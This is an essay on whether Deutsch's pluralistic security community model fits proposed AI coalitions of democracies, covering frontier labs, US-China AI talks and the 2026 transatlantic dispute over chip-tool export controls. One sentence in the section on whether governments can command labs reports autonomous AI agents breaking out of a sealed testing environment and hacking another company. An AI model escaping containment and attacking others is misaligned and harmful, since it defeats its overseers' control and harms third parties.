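# Limits of the pluralistic security community as a model for international order in the age of AI

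## What Deutsch's model requires and what AI proposals take from it

A pluralistic security community is a group of sovereign states whose people no longer expect to fight one another. The United States and Canada are the usual example. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues gave the idea its standard form in 1957, in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*. They wanted to know how some groups of states had stopped expecting war, and whether the countries around the North Atlantic could do the same. Nearly seventy years later, writers on AI policy are proposing coalitions of democracies that look much like the communities Deutsch described.

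The book came out of a group of political scientists and historians at Princeton, which Deutsch joined in 1953. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024), Deutsch combined the group's findings with his own thinking. The historians supplied cases of political communities that had held together or broken up, such as the failed union of Sweden and Norway. The team used these cases to identify conditions for lasting peace, then assessed how far the North Atlantic countries met them. An appendix contains measurements of trade and mail flows among 15 of those countries.

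Deutsch thought that communication holds groups together, and that trade, migration, tourism and correspondence slowly build what he called a "we-feeling". His study of war therefore included counting letters. If exchanges between two societies grew faster than exchanges within each of them, he took it as a sign that a new community might be forming.

Deutsch defined a security community as a group of people with "real assurance" that they will settle their disputes by some means other than fighting. An amalgamated security community merges its members under one government, as the thirteen American colonies did, while the members of a pluralistic one remain separate sovereign states. Members of both kinds expect peaceful change, which Deutsch defined as resolving social problems, "normally by institutionalized procedures, without resort to large-scale physical force". They can still bargain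 hard, threaten tariffs and resent each other for decades, provided nobody seriously expects their disputes to be settled by military force.

Deutsch thought pluralistic security communities were easier to achieve and maintain than amalgamated ones. He listed eight conditions for amalgamation, including a distinctive way of life, high social mobility and a widening political elite. His list for pluralistic communities is much shorter. Members need compatible values on matters important to political decisions, and mutual responsiveness, meaning that each government can answer the others' needs and messages "quickly, adequately and without resort to violence".

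Summaries of Deutsch's model differ over whether it has a third condition. Robert Bewick's 2010 student essay for E-International Relations adds mutual predictability of behaviour, while other accounts list only two conditions. Deutsch does count "mutually successful predictions of behavior" as part of a sense of community, in a passage that Adler and Barnett quote in *Security Communities* (1998). It seems safest to treat predictability as a feature of a working community and the other two as entry conditions.

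### The United States and Canada

The border between the United States and Canada was once a military frontier. American forces attacked Canada in the War of 1812, and for decades after the peace both sides built forts and canals to prepare for another war. Britain, which then ran Canada's defence, spent more than £500,000 on such works. Several crises could have led to war. In 1837 loyalist troops burned an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain and the United States nearly fought over the boundary of Maine between 1839 and 1842, and Britain threatened war over Oregon soon afterwards. During the American Civil War, Britain rushed 14,000 troops to Quebec.

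The arming then stopped, for reasons that had very little to do with friendship, according to Sean Shore, whose chapter in Adler and Barnett's book follows the case from 1871 to 1940. The US Army shrank from over a million men in May 1865 to 11,000 in 1866, because tired soldiers wanted to go home and Americans had always disliked large peacetime armies. Many Americans wanted to annex Canada, but they assumed it would eventually join the Union by itself. Canada became a self-governing federation in 1867 and took over its own day-to-day defence from Britain in 1871. Its government promptly cut defence spending by two-thirds and built railways, knowing it could call on the Royal Navy in an emergency.

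Canada and the United States did not plan to create the world's longest undefended border, but each quiet year gave both governments a little more evidence about the other. In 1880 Canada's prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told a closed imperial conference that war with the United States was "in the highest degree improbable". Canadians stayed fairly calm even in 1895, when President Grover Cleveland threatened Britain with war over a boundary in Venezuela. In the First World War Canada sent nearly half a million troops and almost all its heavy artillery to Europe, which left it defenceless against the United States while that country was still neutral.

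Politicians and scholars began to talk of a shared North American identity, with its own peaceful style of politics, only around the time of that war. They could point to the International Joint Commission, which the two countries had set up in 1909 to settle disputes over boundary waters. The commission has three American and three Canadian members, and it decided all but four of its first 110 or so cases unanimously. It is a very clear example of Deutsch's "institutionalized procedures."

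In 1926, a Canadian colonel was still working on a plan to defend against an American invasion, and the US Army War College rehearsed a plan for war with Britain and Canada until 1940. Shore treats these as paper exercises because the civilians in charge thought such a war far-fetched. A war plan therefore does not disprove a security community unless political leaders take it seriously.

Shore argues that Canada did trust the United States and was not merely too weak to act otherwise. Canada challenged the United States when its interests were at stake, most angrily over the Alaskan boundary in 1903, and Macdonald sounded reassured in private. That seems right about Canada. American trust proves less, as Shore concedes, because even a well-armed Canada would have posed little threat. Both countries also disarmed in unusually favorable conditions, since one could fall back on a navy and the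 other was confident that annexation would come peacefully. The case shows that restraint can produce trust, but it is weaker evidence that governments under pressure would choose restraint.

### Trust, identity and values

Shore's sequence is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that growing transactions create community. In North America, demilitarization came first and then allowed the flood of migration, magazines, trade and trade unions that made the two societies alike. Adler and Barnett argued more broadly that counting letters or cargo can show that two societies depend on each other more, but not whether they feel any loyalty to each other. They also thought Deutsch paid too little attention to the politicians and international organizations that turn contact into policy.

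Adler and Barnett's version of the model centres on trust and shared identity. Something first pushes states to coordinate, perhaps a common threat or a new technology. Powerful states, shared ideas, transactions, organizations and what they call social learning then influence one another, producing mutual trust and a collective identity, which sustain the expectation of peaceful change. They define trust as believing despite uncertainty. On this view, whether a weapon is seen as a threat depends largely on who holds it. When France left NATO's integrated command and kept its own nuclear force, its allies did not conclude that France might attack them, although they worried a great deal about a possible Iraqi or Iranian bomb.

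Adler and Barnett divide the growth of a community into nascent, ascendant and mature stages. In the nascent stage governments are looking for ways to coordinate, and if a common enemy brought them together, their security organization is "virtually indistinguishable from a strategic alliance". In the ascendant stage contacts increase, states begin to share intelligence, and they buy weapons on the assumption that they will depend on each other. Once a community crosses the threshold into maturity, its members leave each other out of their worst-case military planning and do not fortify their common borders against invasion.

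Mature communities also vary in how closely they bind their members. A loosely coupled community needs little more than self-restraint and a common identity. Members of a tightly coupled one also habitually help each other, pool military resources and share some of the work of government. Adler and Barnett warn that a community that relies heavily on enforcement is probably not a security community, which is relevant to any designed coalition.

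It is unclear whether the shared values have to be liberal. Deutsch's cases came mostly from the democratic West, and Adler and Barnett name liberalism and democracy as the ideas scholars most readily connect with security communities. But they added that this connection would have to be demonstrated, and that a common commitment to economic development, as in Southeast Asia, might also serve. Andrej Tusicisny examined the values of mass publics in a 2007 article, *Security Communities and Their Values*, and found that scholars had overestimated the role of liberal values and of general trust. The finding about general trust weakens Adler and Barnett's account less than it might seem to, because general trust is trust in people at large, and a government can trust its neighbour without it.

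In 1986 Michael Haas tested twelve of Deutsch's variables on seven regional bodies in Asia and the Pacific, some successful and some not. Compatibility of main values was the principal variable with a statistically significant relationship to success. Seven organizations is a small sample for twelve variables, so the evidence is weak, but it is broadly consistent with Tusicisny's result. States may need compatible values without all needing to be liberal.

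Möller (2003), in *Capitalizing on Difference*, thought later scholars had lost this distinction between compatible and common values. He argued that the shift to common values had substantially altered Deutsch's original idea. In northern Europe, the shift accompanied calls for the formerly socialist countries to adapt to norms that the West prescribed, and Möller feared that such norms would not become firmly established.

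Tusicisny and Raimo Väyrynen also separate interstate security communities, where war between members is very unlikely, from comprehensive ones, where civil war is unthinkable too. Scholars usually put Southeast Asia in the first group and Western Europe in the second. Laurie Nathan went further in 2004, arguing that people "engulfed by internal violence" cannot plausibly be said to live in a security community, however well their governments get on (quoted by Bewick in E-International Relations). Deutsch's definition gives this argument some support because it refers to a group of people. Most of the literature nonetheless focuses on war between states.

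### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a global coalition of democracies to manage advanced AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power for any nation, and that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He therefore wants democracies to secure the lead together.

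Members of the coalition would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and would cooperate to deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI's dangers so that companies would face compatible standards in every member country. At home, Amodei wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models and governments to have the power to block unsafe ones. Ryan (2026) calls this an important argument in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Members would also defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. They would have to renounce AI-powered repression, and they would share the economic benefits, for instance by harmonizing the approval of new drugs.

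Like Amodei, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) look to democracies. In *The Compute Coalition*, published the same month, they argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

Amodei never mentions Deutsch or security communities, so the comparison is an interpretation of his proposal, though a fairly natural one. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which makes the coalition pluralistic in Deutsch's sense. It would begin with ideologically aligned democracies and admit others as they met its standards, until ideally the whole world had joined. Deutsch found that integration usually grew around a strong and advanced core. Adler and Barnett describe such a core as a magnet, citing the former Eastern bloc states that asked to join Western Europe's institutions before anyone invited them. Amodei relies on the same pull when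 he says that membership should become ever more attractive and staying outside ever less so. Members of a security community also need not be neighbours. Adler and Barnett include Australia in the Western one, although it is thousands of miles from the core.

Amodei's proposal resembles Deutsch's model less in how members relate to one another. Amodei asks for common values, the stronger requirement that Möller objected to, and countries that adopted the coalition's standards mainly to get chips might well hold those values as weakly as Möller feared. A more serious difference is that the essay contains no procedure for settling disputes between members. Peaceful change concerns such disputes, while Amodei focuses on adversaries outside the coalition. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* interpreted the plan as an alliance of like-minded democracies walling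 themselves off from autocracies. By Adler and Barnett's stages, that alliance would be nascent at best if it had to start from nothing.

Many of the likely founders of Amodei's proposed coalition have lived at peace with one another for decades, and he can take that peace for granted. His proposal would add new dealings among them over a technology that he expects to decide who holds power. Whether their expectation of peace would hold in these dealings depends partly on who belongs. Deutsch's members were states and peoples, but private companies build the most capable AI models, and China, a leading developer, would start outside the coalition. The answer also depends on how members behave when their interests clash, for example over chip-making machines, and on whether their governments still respond to one another quickly and adequately. Finally, it depends on what the expectation covers,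 since a sincere promise not to invade may offer no protection against an engineered pandemic.

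## Deciding who the members are: AI companies and China

Deutsch's members are political units. Private bodies appear in his work as carriers of trade and mail, and individual merchants and letter-writers matter little. This suited his concern with war between the North Atlantic countries, which only governments could have started. A coalition to manage advanced AI must first identify everyone who can cause or prevent the harm it fears. These include a few frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), the Chinese government, Chinese AI companies, and anyone who downloads a model that one of those companies has published.

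### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities in software, which helps both people who want to patch them and people who want to break in. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the company shared it with selected technology and security firms and with US government agencies, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. In early June 2026 the European Union negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access too.

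That negotiation is hard to place in Deutsch's scheme. A union of 27 states was bargaining with a private company over something the union wanted for its own security. Mutual responsiveness is between governments, but here Anthropic had to answer first. The US government had the final say, and used it the same month to issue an order that cut off foreign users.

Around the same time, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at their summit in France. The German Marshall Fund reports that they jointly asked for a US-led coalition with binding rules for frontier AI. It would cover access to advanced models, chip controls that shut out adversaries, and cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Companies have always lobbied over treaties, so the lunch alone proves little. These companies are unusual, though, because they would supply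 the coalition's main asset and also be the main thing it had to regulate.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI addressed the other labs in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They called this position "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

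The parties to such an agreement would be companies, and "every frontier lab" is not limited to labs in a coalition of democracies. A Chinese lab could in principle sign. The labs might then have an agreement that included Chinese developers while their governments had one that left China out. Deutsch's model does not explain how the two agreements would work together.

### Whether governments can command the labs

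A defender of the model can reply that none of this matters much, because every lab is subject to the laws of some state. Anthropic negotiated with the EU only as long as Washington let it. If governments can command the labs, a community of governments already covers them, as it covers arms manufacturers. Dhar would agree at least that governments are responsible, writing in *The Algorithm and the Alliance* that they "cannot outsource responsibility for public safety" even when destabilizing capabilities come out of corporate labs.

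The reply is right about war, since nobody thinks Anthropic's choice of customers makes fighting between Europe and the United States more likely. The companies therefore don't weaken the model as an account of which states keep the peace with each other. They become a problem for it when the coalition is also supposed to control AI.

The power to command AI labs belongs mostly to one member, the United States. The three labs whose chiefs went to the G7 lunch all answer to American owners or American law. Other members can regulate what those labs sell in their markets but cannot direct what they build. For most of the coalition, then, the state that can command the labs is an ally rather than their own government, and whether that is good enough depends on how the ally behaves.

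A government also has to know what to forbid. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that labs may have private models stronger than any they have published, and an official cannot restrict a system the government doesn't know about. Legal authority also doesn't prevent accidents. The German Marshall Fund mentions an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed testing environment and hacked another company. No government ordered this, and any government order could only have come afterwards. A coalition could partly address these problems by requiring labs to disclose what they are building and to admit outside testers, which is roughly what Amodei wants domestically. But these would be rules for companies, which Deutsch's work does not provide.

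### China against Deutsch's conditions

The most basic requirement of a pluralistic security community is real assurance that disputes will not lead to fighting, and China and the United States do not have it. China has never renounced the use of force over Taiwan, and American forces plan for a war there. Even the two countries' successful negotiations reflect this lack of assurance. In November 2024 their presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The agreement was worth making mainly because each government can imagine the other using nuclear weapons.

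Compatible values need not be liberal ones, so one-party rule does not by itself exclude China from a security community with the United States. The two governments share some views on AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were further apart on regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The two governments can build on their shared wish to keep humans in charge, but it does not make their aims compatible on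 Taiwan, which matters far more to whether they fight.

Mutual responsiveness has improved from a low base. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the White House said the presidents had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). By November, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models too (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

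The two governments have not yet shown that they can exchange quick or adequate answers through the new channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments have not even agreed on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both presidents would use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

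The record on predictability is mixed. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Regular meetings give each side some idea of what the other will do next. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test a fragile détente.

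China therefore cannot be a member now.

### What leaving China out costs

The drawback is clearest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka measured how far they trail the best closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap between open and closed models at a little over four months, based on how long a task each kind can complete.

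If labs in the coalition withhold a dangerous capability, a company outside it may publish a model with a comparable one about three months later, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The delay still gives defenders time to patch software, which is the point of Glasswing. The gap is also probably wider for some skills than a general index suggests. The German Marshall Fund thought Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, although they reportedly did most of what Anthropic's weaker public model, Fable 5, could do.

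China's exclusion is only part of the problem, however. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese company stopped publishing its models tomorrow, people could still download an American one about six months behind. On these figures, an agreement with Beijing that ended Chinese open releases would widen the gap between open and closed models by roughly three months, unless American companies stopped as well. Supporters of exclusion can add, perhaps rightly, that today's gap would be even smaller without chip controls. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", which ought to slow its labs eventually, even if it has not yet set them back very far.

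### Rivals now, and perhaps not always

Deutsch's conditions don't permanently exclude any country. Britain and the United States came close to war several times before they stopped expecting it. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), the political scientist Charles Kupchan found that such changes follow a common sequence. One state, usually under strain elsewhere, gives up something important enough for its rival to notice. The two then trade acts of restraint. Their societies begin to mix, and eventually politicians and the public describe the other country in a new way. Britain took the first step when it gave way to President Cleveland over the Venezuelan boundary.

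Kupchan thinks diplomacy builds security communities and trade follows, which agrees with what Shore found in North America. He also thinks the type of regime matters less than people suppose. One of his security communities is the Concert of Europe, in which Britain kept the peace after 1815 with autocratic Russia, Austria and Prussia. This is somewhat encouraging about China, but Kupchan also finds that similar social orders and cultures help, and the United States and China have neither. His cases include the Soviet Union and China, which were close partners in the 1950s and open rivals by the 1960s. Even the successful cases took years, while Amodei and others expect AI to transform the balance of power very soon.

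A security regime might be possible sooner. Robert Jervis used the term in a 1982 article for rules that let states hold back because they believe others will do the same. Members of a regime still regard war as possible, but they keep the rules because they expect to be safer that way in the long run. Jervis's best example was the Concert of Europe, which Kupchan counts as a security community, so the line between the two is evidently not sharp. He thought regimes were hardest to build in matters of security, because a state that wrongly trusts a rival may not be able to recover.

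Jervis set several conditions for a security regime. The great powers must want one, each must believe that the others also value mutual security, and none may think that expansion is the best way to be safe. AI poses a problem for the last condition. Bessent told reporters that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Getting ahead in AI differs from seizing territory, but if both governments believe that safety depends on being ahead, they cannot both feel safe, which leaves little basis for a regime.

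Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race for it would risk war, loss of control of the AI and the end of democracy at home, so even the likely winner should prefer mutual restraint. Many people conclude from the same assumption that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it is confident that the other is holding back, and verification could provide that confidence.

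They expect verification to work partly because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. I find this hard to reconcile with the fact that labs in 2026 sell closely related versions of their strongest models to the public.

States can set up a regime without full verification. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by Mazarr for the research organization RAND, proposes one that requires very little trust. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, rather than threaten sabotage as some strategists recommend. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, such as dispersed data centres, stronger cyberdefences and better disaster recovery, so that neither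 side could gain much from a sudden attack.

Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for the promises to work on their own. He wants to reduce each side's uncertainty and limit the damage if a promise is broken, without asking for trust in Adler and Barnett's sense. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country mastery over the other. If progress came suddenly, both the monitoring and the promises would be under much greater strain.

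Rivals could share some safety research in the meantime. Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas and asked whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judged cooperation easier on verification and shared protocols. Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model, for example, does not make the model any better, and shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They were warier of shared infrastructure, which a rival could turn to other uses, and of joint evaluations, because the techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities can also help someone improve them.

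Even verification has risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, because both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

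Their ranking helps in judging the official talks. One protocol they recommend is a shared definition of an AI incident, with rules on what to report and to whom, which the new US-China channel seems to lack. Sharing methods for testing models, which Bessent also expects, is riskier if it extends to cyberweapons or other sensitive abilities. The two governments would probably do better to finish the incident channel first.

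### A community was never meant to hold every rival

Deutsch's idea of a security community does not require rivals to be members. He was writing about the North Atlantic in the middle of the Cold War, with the Soviet Union outside, and the Western countries went on to keep the peace among themselves while they dealt with Moscow through deterrence and arms control. A community of democracies without China would likewise be an ordinary security community.

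This defence works, but it narrows what the model can be used for. Deutsch described peace among members and left relations with outsiders to other arrangements. Amodei's coalition is supposed to manage a technology that outsiders also build, and that some of them release for anyone to copy, which the Soviet Union did not do with its nuclear weapons.

Such a coalition would also need a regime with China, and the two could easily undermine each other. Mazarr wants the United States to show that it will not use AI to subjugate others. In an earlier essay, which Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who had read both would have good reason to doubt the American reassurance.

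## Checking how allies treat one another over chips and AI models

A coalition of democracies would consist mostly of American allies. In 2026 these countries were already arguing about who may sell chip-making machines to China and who may use the strongest American models. Both disputes are consistent with Deutsch's model, because nobody expected a war over export licences, but they bear on mutual responsiveness and predictability. If allies ignore each other's messages, or surprise each other on matters they think vital, they may remain at peace while the cooperation Amodei wants fails.

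A third dispute that year, over Greenland, did involve a threat of force, so it needs different treatment.

The political scientist Simon Koschut divided the decay of a security community into four stages: dysfunction, decline, denial and disintegration. His book *Normative Change and Security Community Disintegration* (2016) describes decay as a process in which shared norms lose influence over members. Together with Deutsch's conditions, the stages suggest some signs to look for. In ordinary friction, governments bargain hard but still use the channels they have agreed on. Dysfunction would show when they bypass those channels, and decline when allies stop expecting a fair answer and arrange to depend on each other less. Denial would mean that a government openly rejected the rule against force, and disintegration that members began planning seriously for war with each other.

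### Chip tools, from understanding to ultimatum

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and China has been unable to buy those since 2019, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The current dispute is mainly about older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and can still make many of the chips China needs.

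In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding to limit sales of chipmaking tools to China. Each ally then wrote its own rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Netherlands for some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in September. In October the United States claimed authority over two more types of ASML machine, and about a year later the Dutch government took over licensing them. When the United States widened its controls again in December 2024, it exempted both countries from the part that covered foreign-made tools.

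The United States pressed its allies, they responded by adopting national rules, and it mostly left enforcement to them. The process was untidy, but fairly close to what Deutsch meant by responsiveness.

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would replace that bargaining with a deadline, giving allies 150 days to match American controls. If they could not show progress, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls on their companies, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The department would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, by which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American software, technology or components. The bill would ban the sale anywhere in China of "chokepoint" tools, which China cannot make for itself. It would also cut off five Chinese chipmakers, including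 Huawei and SMIC, from a much wider range of equipment and technical support. A waiver would allow more time for talks.

The American case for the bill is better than its critics usually acknowledge. Current controls often name particular companies, and Chinese buyers get around them through subsidiaries and front companies. American toolmakers also give up sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors can pick up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Kim's office quotes, says China has used such gaps to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools. From Washington's perspective, the allies have been slow to respond. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it prudent to try partnership before extraterritorial controls.

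Some of the bill's supporters overstate the gap, however. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* describes Dutch and Japanese firms as currently having no matching restrictions, but both countries have restricted sales since 2023. They have not adopted the full set of American restrictions, especially those on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own.

ASML has a lot to lose from further limits on exports to China. It has told investors that China will provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the share for 2025 at 27 percent. Politico puts it at nearly a third, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The 2025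 figures may differ because some counts cover machines but not servicing. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but CSIS makes a similar point. It estimates that China produces about 1 percent of the lithography equipment it needs, and notes that Beijing now wants chip factories to buy at least half their equipment at home.

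The allies also do not entirely share Washington's purpose. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that European capitals have no interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with those of the closed American labs. Amodei assumes that the members of his coalition will agree to deny chips and chip tools to adversaries. On this evidence, some of the most likely members agree about the most advanced tools but disagree about much of the rest.

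### Japan

The bill would hit Japan about as hard as the Netherlands. According to McGuire, chip-making equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. At a minimum, the bill covers DUV immersion lithography machines, which both Nikon and ASML make, and cryogenic etching machines, which carve very deep features into a chilled wafer and which Tokyo Electron has developed. Tokyo Electron made roughly two-fifths of its sales in China in the financial year to March 2025, so it may be even more exposed than ASML.

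According to CSIS, the Japanese and Dutch governments have both taken significant steps against advanced Chinese factories, often discreetly, partly because of American pressure and while trying not to provoke Beijing. CSIS says both prefer to work through multilateral agreements, and neither welcomes a mandate from a foreign legislature. It also says neither can control goods not covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country export-control agreement. This appears to conflict with the national rules of 2023, which went beyond the Wassenaar list.

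A more persuasive objection, from CSIS, is that 150 days could be too short even for a government that wanted to comply, because joining a new regime for DUV machines would take a lot of legislative work in either country.

The Commerce Department may also be badly placed to hold such talks. CSIS reports that its export control bureau has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated the earlier agreements. The bureau has also restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its officials' contact with foreign governments. This is probably the most worrying detail in the dispute for Deutsch's model, because mutual responsiveness requires officials who hear from other governments. A deadline adds to the problem if one side no longer has the staff to meet it.

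### Joining the pact and fighting the bill

On 23 June 2026 the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to argue against the MATCH Act. While there, he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia already belonged. The European Commission joined on the same day as the Dutch, who had attended the launch but waited so that they could move with their European partners.

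Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped to show Congress it was a reliable partner whose existing restrictions were enough. Members of a working community ought to be able to join a pact and also fight a bill from the country that leads it, even if this may look inconsistent. Sjoerdsma objected to the method, saying in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) that cooperation has to be voluntary and that coercion makes it very difficult. He also said that an industry so important to the Dutch economy is "a matter for us to decide."

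Other events that month suggest that trust was already weakening. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just accused ASML of evading the rules, saying that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody had published any evidence. In late May the Dutch government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's login system for public services, because it feared that US law could be used to obtain Dutch data. A government that fully trusted its ally's laws would have had less reason to intervene, although many governments protect such systems from any foreign owner.

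The bill seemed unlikely to pass until November, when new revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore strengthened its supporters. The Dutch foreign ministry then called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". By early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise" beside the French president in Paris. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes a letter to Congress in which the Dutch parliament argued that Washington risked damaging the technological lead it wanted to protect.

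The EU supported the Dutch. In Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026), the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defends European controls as effective and says there is "no leakage". dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU shares the American security aim but warns against coercion. The phrase "agreed not imposed", in the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026), sums up the European position.

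The EU could go further by using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since late 2023 that lets it answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on investment and public contracts. Using it against the United States over chip tools would be a serious escalation, and Šefčovič's language in late November suggested he still hoped persuasion would work. EU states also decide on export licences individually, so American pressure falls on the Netherlands first and on the EU only indirectly.

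Congress moved ahead anyway. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to put three chip-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate had sent its version of the MATCH Act to the Banking Committee in April (U.S. Congress, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them. The MATCH Act was therefore close to passage in early December but not law.

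By then, negotiators had softened one provision but kept the deadline. The original bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised version would allow it with American permission. This moved the bill closer to the Dutch position, whether or not Dutch lobbying caused the change.

### How serious is the chip dispute?

By Koschut's stages, most of this is friction, with some dysfunction. Ministers visited, a parliament wrote to a legislature, and the bill changed. None of the governments questioned the peace between them. The dysfunction is the threat to bypass the channel that produced the 2023 rules. Adler and Barnett's warning about communities that rely heavily on enforcement applies here, because the bill would hold the community's members together by threatening their companies.

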